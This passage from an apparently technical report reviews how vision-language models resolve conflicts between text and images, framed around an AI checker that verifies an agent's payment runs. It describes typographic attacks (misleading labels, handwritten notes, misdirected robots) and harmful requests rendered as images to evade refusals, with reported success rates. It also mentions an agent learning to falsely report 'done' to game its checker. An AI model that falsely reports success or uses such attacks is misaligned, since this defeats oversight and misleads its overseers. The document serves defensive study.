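*Mixed Signals* also shows that a model's preference can reverse within a single task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered the text in five sets of problems from mathematics, science and spatial description. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text, counting only problems the model had solved when text and image agreed. In the published version, the reported bias ranges from 56.8 points towards the image to 85.1 points towards the text.

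In the graph problems, the text was a table of numbers showing which points were joined, and the image was a drawing of the same graph. Models tended to follow the table when the graph had few connections, but most followed only the drawing once there were 32 or more. Models also shifted from text to image when they had to find where a polynomial equals zero. They used the formula when the polynomial was a straight line, but turned increasingly to the plot for higher degrees. The plot marked the answers in red, so reading it was easier than solving the equation.

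*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) seems to find the opposite for counting. The researchers tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B on photographs whose objects each model had counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe more objects than the picture showed, for instance four waterlilies where there were three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but repeated the false one in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more than four, they repeated the false number in up to 80–90% of cases, and one picture of nine cats was described as showing fifty-nine.

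In *Mixed Signals*, models relied more on the image as the task got harder, whereas in the counting study they relied more on the text. Both results make sense if models tend to follow whichever source is easier to use. A bigger graph makes the table of numbers harder to work through, while a bigger group of cats makes the picture harder to count but leaves the number in the prompt just as easy to read. The models in the counting study also gave the true count a lower probability when there were five or more objects, which is consistent with this explanation.

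Differences in how easily a model handles text and images can't fully explain its bias, though. In the preprint of *Mixed Signals*, GPT-4o was about equally accurate at judging whether a function was convex or concave from the formula alone (94.1%) and from the plot alone (92.5%), yet it had a 65.2-point bias towards the formula. On spatial descriptions, it was far more accurate with text alone (98.8%) than with the image alone (67.7%), yet it had a slight bias towards the image.

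The counting result is more worrying for a checker, because the agent's message that the payment went through is still one simple sentence however crowded the screen becomes.

### Models that follow the image

LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed false text in 86% of conflicts over photographs, but it was much less likely to go against the picture when the picture conflicted only with common sense. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed it odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and gave it a sentence to complete. Without the wolf picture, the model gave "moon" a 78% probability of being the next word. With the pictures, it favoured the common-sense completion in only 27% of cases across the whole set, and Gemma3-12B did so in 24%.

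Pictures also often overrode expectations in other experiments. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asked five models what is usually true while showing them an altered image. Their accuracy fell from 86–96% without a conflict to 17.7–55.7%, because they reported what was in the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested both kinds of conflict. Its models reported an object's altered colour on 64–79% of clear images. But when they were shown a blurred marker and given an interval in words, 39–78% of their answers were exactly the interval's midpoint.

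These results separate two of the causes of a wrong pass. A language prior alone seems less likely to override the image than a supplied sentence that states the answer. This is only slightly reassuring about a checker's general expectation that payments succeed, because the odd feature in these pictures is usually the main subject, while an error notice may be a tiny part of a screenshot.

Some models also prefer the image to supplied text. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. In each of 1,000 examples, a sentence, a picture and a recording had different subjects, and the model had to choose the option that best described what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten models chose the picture's subject more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence's subject in 7%. When the examples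 contained only a sentence and a picture, all ten models favoured the picture.

The question in that study has no correct answer. A sentence about a squawking bird doesn't contradict the picture of a car beside it, and a person might well say that the example was mainly about the car. The result shows which input dominates a summary, but it is weaker evidence of which one a model follows when the two disagree about a fact.

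Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, studied a situation closer to the checker's problem and used newer models. They wrote 229 short reports that each contradicted a chart on a particular figure. They told the models that the sources conflicted and that neither had priority, which a checker wouldn't normally be told. When the chart was slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. Both followed the report much more often when the blur got worse. In a different task, the researchers put one arithmetic problem in an image and another in the text. GPT-5.6-Luna answered the text problem in 60–66% of cases, even when both were perfectly legible.

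How strongly VLMs favour text can differ as much between models as between tasks, so no single figure describes it. In *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts, and Qwen2.5-VL did so in 80.7% of the same set. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) tested models that were told whether to report the image or the caption. LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when it had to report the caption, although a model of that name readily repeated false numbers in the counting study.

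### When it makes sense to follow the text

A model can use a false description that states an answer more easily than a photograph it has to interpret. In Deng and colleagues' own checks on photographs, GPT-4o answered 78.4% of questions correctly from the image alone and 90.1% from a correct description alone. Claude Sonnet and Molmo-7B-D also did better with the description. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that a model can give more weight to visual evidence and still follow the text if the text is the stronger evidence.

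Whether following the text is a mistake depends on how often it is true, and the models in these experiments mostly have no way of knowing that. Suppose a share q of the descriptions is correct. GPT-4o got 17.6% right from false descriptions alone, so if it always followed the text it would score

0.901q + 0.176(1 − q).

When q is above about 84%, this exceeds the 78.4% the model gets from the image. Most captions and descriptions in ordinary life probably meet that standard, but half of the relevant descriptions in the experiment were false. A high text preference ratio may therefore reflect a reliance on text that works well elsewhere.

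That defense doesn't work for a checker, whose purpose is to catch false messages. If an agent always reports success, a checker that follows the agent's message will pass every unpaid invoice, however rare those are.

Most of these experiments also require the model to choose between the text and the image. Ghosh and colleagues say their design doesn't test whether a model notices the contradiction, expresses uncertainty or declines to answer. They add that blurring a chart makes it harder to read but no less correct. A model that switches to the report when the chart is blurred is responding to legibility, and may be unable to tell a reliable report from an unreliable one.

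A company could measure this on its own records. It would take runs in which the payment failed, leave the screenshots and actions unchanged, and show the checker three versions of the closing message: one that admits the failure, one that claims success and one about something else. The rise in the false acceptance rate when the message claims success would measure the additional errors caused by following the text. Repeating the test on successful payments would show whether a checker that resists false claims has also started to ignore true ones.

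## Why text wins and how models weigh the two sources

A model could follow a false caption because the caption gives it stronger evidence than the image does, or because the model gives captions more weight than equally informative images. Counting how often a model follows the text doesn't distinguish these causes, which call for different remedies. For example, suppose a model checks an agent's payments using screenshots. It needs a sharper screenshot if it can barely read an error notice, but different training if it reads the notice and still relies on the agent's closing message.

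In October 2026, Barua and colleagues separated the two with a model that psychologists use to explain what people report when their senses conflict, such as when they see one thing and hear another.

### Adding up the evidence

Take a photograph of a clear blue sky and a caption that describes the sky as overcast and grey. When someone asks what colour the sky is, the VLM gives each answer some probability. Its preference for the text's answer, a_T, over the image's answer, a_V, is the log-odds

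s = ln [P(a_T | text, image) ÷ P(a_V | text, image)].

If the model gives "grey" a probability of 80% and "blue" 20%, then s = ln 4, or about 1.4. A score of zero means the model has no preference, and a negative score means it favours the image.

Bayes' rule splits this score into what the two sources contribute and what the model expected beforehand:

s = ln [P(text, image | a_T) ÷ P(text, image | a_V)] + ln [P(a_T) ÷ P(a_V)].

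The last term, written π0, is the language prior expressed as a number. The first term measures how much more likely this caption and photograph would be if the sky were grey than if it were blue. The next step assumes that the text and the image are independent once the answer is fixed. The probability of the pair is then the product of two separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

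s = e_T + e_V + π0.

Here e_T = ln [P(text | a_T) ÷ P(text | a_V)] is the text evidence. The image evidence, e_V, is the same log ratio for the image, and it is usually negative because the image supports a_V.

Three extra questions are enough to measure these terms. Asking about the sky with neither source gives π0. Asking with only the caption gives e_T + π0, and asking with only the photograph gives e_V + π0. Suppose the three scores are −0.5, 3.0 and −3.0. Then e_T is 3.5 and e_V is −2.5. The predicted score with both sources is 3.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance of "grey". Adding the caption-only and photograph-only scores would count the prior twice.

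So far each source moves the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. Real models may not work that way, so Barua and colleagues give each source a weight:

s = βT·e_T + βV·e_V + π0.

If βT ÷ βV is above one, the model gives text more weight than image evidence of the same strength. The researchers fitted one pair of weights for each model on each dataset, so the weights could not change from question to question.

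### How well the rule predicts

The test set had 2,765 questions: 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as streets. Each came with a passage that supported a different answer than the image did. The passages for the documents and photographs came from Deng and colleagues' benchmark. The test used four open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

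The researchers combined six levels of image blur with six levels of word noise, which replaced between none and all of the passage with random words, to make 36 versions of every question. They fitted the weights on the 11 versions with at most one damaged source, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions in the 25 versions with both sources damaged.

They also tried rival rules. The table shows R², the share of the variation in preferences that each rule accounts for.

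| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the source that gives the more confident answer | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with equal weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also let each source's pull depend on the other | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also fit a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

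The poor fit of the first rule suggests that the models combine the two sources rather than picking the clearer one. The fourth rule matters most for a checker. It would have fitted better if a clear image made a model discount the text, but it improved R² by at most 0.001. A clear "payment failed" notice would therefore count as evidence against the agent's closing message, but it wouldn't reduce the weight the checker gives that message.

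The weights also carried over to new kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the images and had a language model rewrite the passages to be less and less definite. In one passage, a ski brand went from "clearly visible" to faintly visible, then to partial lettering, then to gear from a well-known French brand. Weights fitted on blur and word noise predicted the models' preferences here almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² within 0.021 for every model. This suggests that the weights are a fairly stable property of a model on a given kind of material.

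These results all concern the probabilities of two fixed answers. When the models could reason before choosing between the answers, their choice matched the sign of s in 75–82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives another reason to be careful with the word "combine". Its test paired an image of a blurred marker with an interval stated in words. In all six models, the average weight on the image rose with the image's reliability, though only 0.11 to 0.82 times as steeply as it would for an ideal observer. But many answers were exactly the interval's midpoint, so an average image weight of 0.3 often came from a model that copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others. The two findings are compatible if the evidence adds up in the probabilities but the model still has to give a single answer, as a checker must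 when it returns pass or fail.

### How one model can lean both ways

On undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, for every model on every dataset. The test's design partly explains this, since the passages state an answer and the images have to be interpreted.

Qwen3.5-4B gives text about two thirds as much weight as images for both documents and street scenes. On documents, the text evidence is 1.44 times as strong as the image evidence, so the weighted text-to-image ratio is 1.44 × 0.66 = 0.95 and the image wins narrowly. On street scenes, the text evidence is 2.88 times as strong, so the ratio is 2.88 × 0.675 = 1.94 and the text wins easily.

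| Material | Text evidence | Image evidence | Weighted text | Weighted image | Prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | −3.03 | 2.36 | −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | −3.01 | 2.61 | −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Street scenes | 4.77 | −1.65 | 2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

On documents, the image outweighs the text by so little that the average prior cancels the difference. In the experiment, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image on clean documents, but even the mildest blur made it favour the text. Barua and colleagues had also shrunk the documents to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count, to match the photographs. A checker would probably get more evidence from full-size scans.

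Gemma3-4B shows the reverse. It leaned towards text more than Qwen3.5-4B did, although it weighted the two sources almost equally on documents and photographs and gave text only modestly more weight on street scenes. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" reported in earlier work comes largely from stronger textual evidence, which the weights can amplify or offset. Larger versions of two of the models gave text less weight relative to images. The ratio of text weight to image weight was 1.06–1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL at 3 billion parameters and 0.97–1.03 at 7 billion, and it was below one on all three datasets for Gemma3-12B. Nobody has published such weights for the large commercial models.

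An error notice that fills less than one per cent of a screenshot may provide very little image evidence, so even a model that favours images over text could mark the failed payment as successful. Enlarging that part of the screenshot would be a sensible first remedy because it strengthens the evidence without changing the model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had already found a similar pattern with coloured shapes. They made the images harder by adding clutter or shrinking the target, and the text harder by turning it into a riddle, such as a square that shares its colour with a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy H, which is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Their measure of relative uncertainty was

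2(H_text − H_image) ÷ (H_text + H_image),

with each H taken from a run that had only that source. In all six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as this number rose.

A model's balance point is the relative difficulty of text and image at which it follows each half the time. For the Qwen models it was below zero, meaning that text had to be clearly easier than the image to win half the time. For the LLaVA models it was near zero or above. Ranking models by balance point can reverse the order given by counting how often they follow the image. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because it found these images easier to read. After accounting for that difference, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images.

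### What researchers changed inside the networks

Weights and balance points summarise a model's behaviour. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce it. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between token positions. Researchers can disable a head or overwrite part of the network's internal state with values from another run. If the answer changes, the part they altered helped to produce it.

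*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* used this approach on prompts that overstate the number of objects in a photograph. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and ranked the heads by how often this made the model switch to the true number. They then disabled the top-ranked heads together, three in Qwen2-VL-7B and ten each in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. The share of answers that repeated the false number fell from 43% to 1% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 57% to 3% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 64% to 10% in Janus-Pro-7B. All three models gave the true number in 71–78% of cases, up from 31–46%.

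Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered the repetition by only 2 to 6 points. Ordinary counting stayed about the same or improved, and the models could still copy a sentence on request. The same heads also affected answers about colour. When the prompt gave an object the wrong colour, LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted it in 99% of cases, but in only 5% with the heads disabled. The effect was smaller in Janus-Pro-7B, where the share fell from 85% to 45%.

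LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, Qwen2. They shared their two most influential heads and half of their top ten, which suggests that they inherited much of the copying from the language model.

A language prior seems to work differently. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* showed models an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked for either its colour in the picture or the usual colour of strawberries. When the researchers disabled a set of 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads, 68–96% of the answers that had correctly given the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers that had reported the picture changed. The models therefore reported the picture by default and needed those heads to answer from general knowledge.

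Those heads were mostly in the second half of the network, while many of the heads that copied false numbers were in the first layer. Repeating a supplied sentence and recalling what is usually true may therefore be separate processes, so a fix for one might not help with the other. However, the two studies used different models and methods.

When a model answers with an object's usual colour instead of the pictured one, it may have failed to register the pictured colour, or it may have registered it and answered otherwise. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on recoloured objects such as a blue banana. Simple classifiers could identify the pictured colour from a model's internal state almost equally well whether the model then answered "blue"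 or "yellow".

The researchers then ran nine of the models on an ordinary yellow banana and copied the internal states from one layer into the run with the blue banana. When they copied the states at every token position, 60–84% of the answers changed from the picture's colour to the usual one. Copying only the last position changed 0–1% of the answers, and copying only the text positions changed 0–2%, so nearly all of the effect came from the image positions.

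This intervention shows where the network carries colour information, but it is weak evidence that language expectations override vision. The researchers inserted states from a picture of a yellow banana, and yellow is also the usual colour of a banana, so a model that answered "yellow" may have been reporting the inserted picture. The classifiers are better evidence, although a classifier can sometimes extract information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A banana's colour is much easier to register than a line of small print, so the result doesn't show that a checker has read the error notice.

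Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct three models' answers by adjusting internal states in the models' early layers. Accuracy, initially 84–88%, rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Disabling heads had a far larger effect in the counting experiments, where the false number came from the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues recorded which answer was ahead after each layer of their models. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the lead switched between the text's answer and the image's answer more often when the decision was close, averaging 1.43 switches near the balance point and 0.71 when one source was clearly easier. Because they read the models' internal states without altering them, the experiment doesn't show that the switches cause the outcome.

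A company needs access to a model's internals to use any of these interventions. It could disable heads in an open model it runs itself, but usually not in a commercial model it reaches through an API.

### Does the training data explain it?

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they train on far more pure text than text paired with images. Let N be the number of pure-text examples and M the number of examples that include images. The researchers derive upper limits on the expected error for each kind of data. In simplified form,

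limit for text = a_text + [M ÷ (N + M)] × c + g

limit for images = a_image + [N ÷ (N + M)] × c + g.

The a terms are the lowest errors the model could reach on each kind of data, and g reflects the limited size of the training set. The term c is the largest gap that any setting of the model's parameters could produce between the errors on the two kinds of data. With nine text examples for every example with an image, the limits include 0.1c for text and 0.9c for images.

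The argument is plausible but far from a proof. The upper limit on error can be higher for images even if the actual error is not. And a model that is worse at reading images might just make more mistakes, rather than follow the text when the two conflict.

The fine-tuning results in the same paper also count against a simple reading of the ratio. A thousand extra examples made LLaVA-NeXT-7B far more accurate when the text was false, yet so few examples can hardly have changed the overall balance between text and images. Their content seems to have mattered more, since some of them paired false text with a correct image. The mix within that small set still mattered, because without the text-only examples the model could start rejecting text indiscriminately.

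*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* proposes instead that a model learns to use an input if that input adds information in training that the others don't. Its clearest evidence comes from robot control. The researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, by giving it an instruction for a different task in the same scene. The model carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in scenes where only the instruction had identified the task during training, but 0–1% of the time in scenes where the arrangement of objects had always revealed the task. In the second case the model neglected the text, which suggests that a preference for text isn't built into models of this kind.

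One direct test contradicted this account. The researchers retrained a model on camera images that each had a coloured square in the corner revealing the task. The model should have learned to rely on the square and neglect the instruction, but it still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. The researchers think the instruction had an advantage because the base model could already use it. Text has a similar advantage in a VLM built on a trained language model, though nobody has run this experiment on a checker.

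If the account does carry over, training a checker on records in which agents nearly always report honestly will do little to teach it to use the screenshots. The training set would need many failed runs in which the agent claims success.

### Is following the text rational?

A model may be right to follow text if most text is true, and the cue-combination results give this view some support. Models rely more on the image when the text is garbled and more on the text when the image is blurred, much as people rely more on their other senses when one becomes less reliable.

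However, these experiments varied how clearly a passage stated its answer, but not who wrote it or why. The models also showed little sign of telling true text from false. When the text and the image led LLaVA-NeXT-7B to different answers about photographs, it followed the text in 86% of cases, whether the text was true or false. People, by contrast, also consider whether two signals come from the same source before combining them.

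A statement can also be usually true and tell the checker almost nothing. Bayes' rule in odds form shows why:

odds of success after the message = odds before × P(message | success) ÷ P(message | failure).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent sends a "done" message in 95% of the runs that succeed and 80% of the runs that fail. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, so the message multiplies the odds of success by only 1.19. If 95 of every 100 payments go through, about 96% of the "done" messages are true. But a checker who assumed every payment went through, without reading the messages, would be right 95% of the time.

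The next table starts from a harder set of runs, 70% of which succeeded. The percentages in the first, second and last rows are invented. In the third row, the figure for failures comes from Advani's customer-service conversations, and the 95% is also an assumption.

| What the checker learns | Share of successes | Share of failures | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
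| The agent says "done" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 73% |
| The agent says it failed | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 37% |
| An agent like Advani's says "done" | 95% | 35.6% | 2.67 | 86% |
| The bank's own record shows the payment | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99.6% |

An agent's admission of failure is much stronger evidence than its claim of success, because an agent that usually says "done" has little reason to admit a failure that didn't happen. A sensible checker would therefore weigh the two messages differently, which a single weight on text can't capture.

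For comparison, the passages about documents added 2.36 to Qwen3.5-4B's log-odds on average, after weighting, which multiplies the odds by about 11. If "done" raised a checker's log-odds by the same amount, its estimated chance of success would go from 70% to 96%, when it should rise only to 73% based on the first row of the table. The comparison is rough, because Barua and colleagues average their scores over the words of each answer, but it shows that a response that is reasonable for an ordinary caption can be much too strong when the inspected agent writes the text.

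Even a ratio of 1.19 may give the text too much weight once the checker has the screenshots. The cue-combination model treats text and image as independent evidence, but an agent usually writes its closing message after looking at the same screen. If the agent misread the error notice, its message repeats the mistake. The message adds information only where it reflects something the checker can't see, such as an earlier page.

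Using the checker's verdicts as a training reward can also lower the likelihood ratio, because the agent may learn to say "done" after more of its failures. Once the agent says "done" equally often after successes and failures, the ratio is one and the message provides no evidence about whether the payment went through.

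## Experiments with misleading words inside the image

Words can also mislead a model from inside the picture. The best-known typographic attack needed only a label and an apple.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, classified a photograph of the labeled apple as an iPod.

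### Why CLIP took the apple for an iPod

CLIP doesn't write answers. One encoder turns the image into a vector v and another turns a caption into a vector c. Training on images and captions from the internet made the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption for each option, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and CLIP picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity,

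similarity = (v · c) ÷ (|v| × |c|).

The photograph gets only one vector, which has to represent both the fruit and the writing on it.

Goh and colleagues examined individual neurons in CLIP, the units that make up the network, and found many that respond to a subject in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a face-detecting neuron in an older image classifier hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text. Because an object and its written name activate the same neurons in CLIP, the word "iPod" in an image moves the image vector towards the caption about an iPod, much as a real iPod would. Training on captions probably encourages this. The caption of a bakery photograph often repeats the name on the shop sign, so a model that can read the sign will match more images to their captions.

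CLIP models hold information about both the object in an image and a misleading word placed on it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added wrong labels to photographs and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of CLIP models of several sizes. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, and by the last layer a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time. When the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", however, a model can't answer that the image shows an apple with a piece of paper on it.

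*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured how often such attacks work by digitally adding words to 1,000 photographs. The best attack changed the answer to the intended one in 97% of cases, while another did so in only 36%. The words were chosen through a search for effective ones, so these rates don't apply to arbitrary labels. OpenAI noted that photographs of handwriting often work too, so anyone with a pen can attempt the attack.

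### Handwritten notes in 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a much larger scale. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. The researchers also made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered, to check whether a model recognises the object at all, and one with the same word added back digitally, to check whether computer-made attacks are a fair substitute for handwritten ones.

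In one experiment, 99 models that match images with text, such as CLIP, had to choose between an object's name and the word on a note in the image. Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital ones by 36. One of OpenAI's CLIP encoders fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would score 50%, so this encoder chose the word on the note more often than the object's name.

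Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital attacks closely mirror handwritten ones. For the matching models that recognised objects well, the two had the same outcome on about 85% of photographs. Digital attacks are therefore a reasonable substitute, although they overstate the average effect on these models. The researchers also tested twelve VLMs that answer in text, eight of which did slightly better with digital notes than with handwritten ones. The table shows eleven of these VLMs.

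| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten note | Digital note |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
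| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports newer results on the same photographs. Handwritten notes hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 99.1%. LLaVA-OneVision-8B scored 92.9%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 89.7% and InternVL3.5-8B 78.7%. But on SELF, a benchmark that tailors the misleading text to each picture, GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.8% and InternVL3.5-8B only 4.5%. A model that withstands arbitrary words may therefore still fail when the words are chosen to suit the image.

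### The encoder and the language model

Much of the variation between matching models comes from their training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one encoder that the same team had trained on ten different datasets. All recognised at least 97% of the objects when the writing was covered, but their accuracy ranged from 68% to 92% when handwritten notes were visible. One dataset contained only image-text pairs that an earlier CLIP model had rated as good matches. The encoder trained on it scored 71%, against 89% for the version trained on the unfiltered pool, so selecting data with the older model seems to have passed on its weakness. Encoders with smaller patches also tended to do worse, while the number of parameters made no clear difference.

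Some of the most robust encoders may be unable to read. Seven small encoders, trained on less data, recognised 88–91% of the objects with the handwritten notes covered and 90–91% with them visible. The notes didn't lower their scores on average, most likely because the encoders couldn't read them. This kind of robustness wouldn't help a payment checker, because a checker that can't read would also miss the error notice.

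In a VLM, the language model can make up for some of the encoder's weakness. The three LLaVA-1.6 models in the table all use the CLIP encoder that scored 33.9%, yet the largest scored 84.9%. Size doesn't fully explain the improvement, since the 13B model did no better than the 7B one, the 34B model uses a language model from a different family, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than LLaVA-1.6 34B despite its 90 billion parameters. The larger LLaVA models also did better on reading tests, so a model can resist misleading words without being worse at reading.

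A more robust encoder didn't help in the one direct test. Westerhoff and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder whose own accuracy fell by 25 points when handwritten notes were added, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The retrained model scored 45.5% on images with notes, while the original model scored 54.7%. It was also worse at recognising objects when the writing was covered. The researchers used one small language model and did no tuning, so better training might have changed the result. They also measured the encoder's robustness on the single vector it uses to match captions, whereas LLaVA passes the vectors of individual image patches to its language model, which may also explain the result.

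Adding a one-sentence warning about typographic attacks to the prompt made almost no difference, although warnings had helped a little in the experiments with false text beside the image.

### Robots that fetch the wrong object

A model's mistake about a label can persist after the label is out of view. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that must find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. The robot's original object detector doesn't respond to written words, so they added CLIP to make the final choice of object, because some other robots rely on similar models.

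Iranmanesh and Liu put misleading printed labels in simulated homes where a robot carried out tasks. Without the labels, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, when it had to put the object down. They tested the labels on those 59 tasks so that they could attribute new errors to the labels. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of these tasks, an attack success rate of 67.8%. It took the label itself in 37 and a knife standing in front of a label in the other three. In seven tasks, it carried the wrong thing to the destination and put it down there.

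The result shows what can happen when a robot lets CLIP decide, but it provides little evidence about other robots. The researchers chose positions where the robot would see the labels easily, although they call the viewing conditions uncontrolled. They also confirmed the weakness in EmbCLIP, a navigation agent built by others, but that agent doesn't pick anything up.

The more important problem for a checker is that the robot stored CLIP's mistaken verdict in a three-dimensional map of the home and later acted on the map without checking again. In several runs, it explored for some seconds before returning to the label. A checker that writes a note about each screenshot and then judges the run from its notes could fail in the same way. If it records a greyed-out "Payment complete" as "payment completed", the error will still be in its notes when it judges the run, even if no later screenshot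 shows a completed payment.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose that the robot confirm a label from several angles before storing it, treat any view with printed text as untrusted, and run the classifier again before it grasps the object. They haven't tested these measures. For a checker, the last measure would mean rechecking the original screenshot before giving the verdict, which takes very little extra work.

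### Two texts in the same place

A checker can also fail by reading one piece of writing and missing another. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 images that each overlay two different phrases, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read both phrases completely in 96% of the images.

The researchers gave the images to GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked only to transcribe all the text, the models got the outlined phrase exactly right in 80–99% of images and the shaded phrase in none. In a second prompt, the researchers told the models that there were two phrases and how to look for each, but no model read the shaded phrase in more than 1% of images.

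When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels a side, the outlines disappeared and the results reversed. The models read the shaded phrase in 94–100% of images, about as well as people did. Since the models can read the shaded letters, İncidelen and colleagues suggest that they prioritize sharp detail over shading when both are present. The researchers didn't test the shaded phrase alone at full size, so the outlines may not be the only obstacle to reading it.

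The models also differed in how they failed. After the second prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 phrases per image and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned 1.87, despite instructions not to guess. Both hardly ever got the shaded phrase right, and the extra phrase was usually unrelated to the real one. Claude Sonnet 5 usually returned only the phrase it could read. In inspection, an invented reading is worse than a missing one because it gives a reviewer less reason to look again.

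İncidelen and colleagues mention stamps, watermarks and archival documents as real cases of overlapping text. An accounts department, for example, might want a model to notice a faint "void" stamp across an invoice. The experiment used only one artificial style of lettering, so we can't infer from it how often a model would miss such a stamp. A company could measure this by testing its checker on stamped documents, at full size and at reduced size.

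### The same words as plain text and as an image

A model that can read the words in an image may still treat them differently from the same words in plain text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) presented each of 1,000 harmful requests as plain text and as an image of black letters on a white background, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The models received a neutral instruction to follow what the image contained. GPT-4o judged an attack successful if the response gave any information that could help with the harmful request. The three commercial models ran with their providers' additional guardrails switched off.

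| Model | Plain text | Image, smallest letters | Image, highest rate at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 48.2% |

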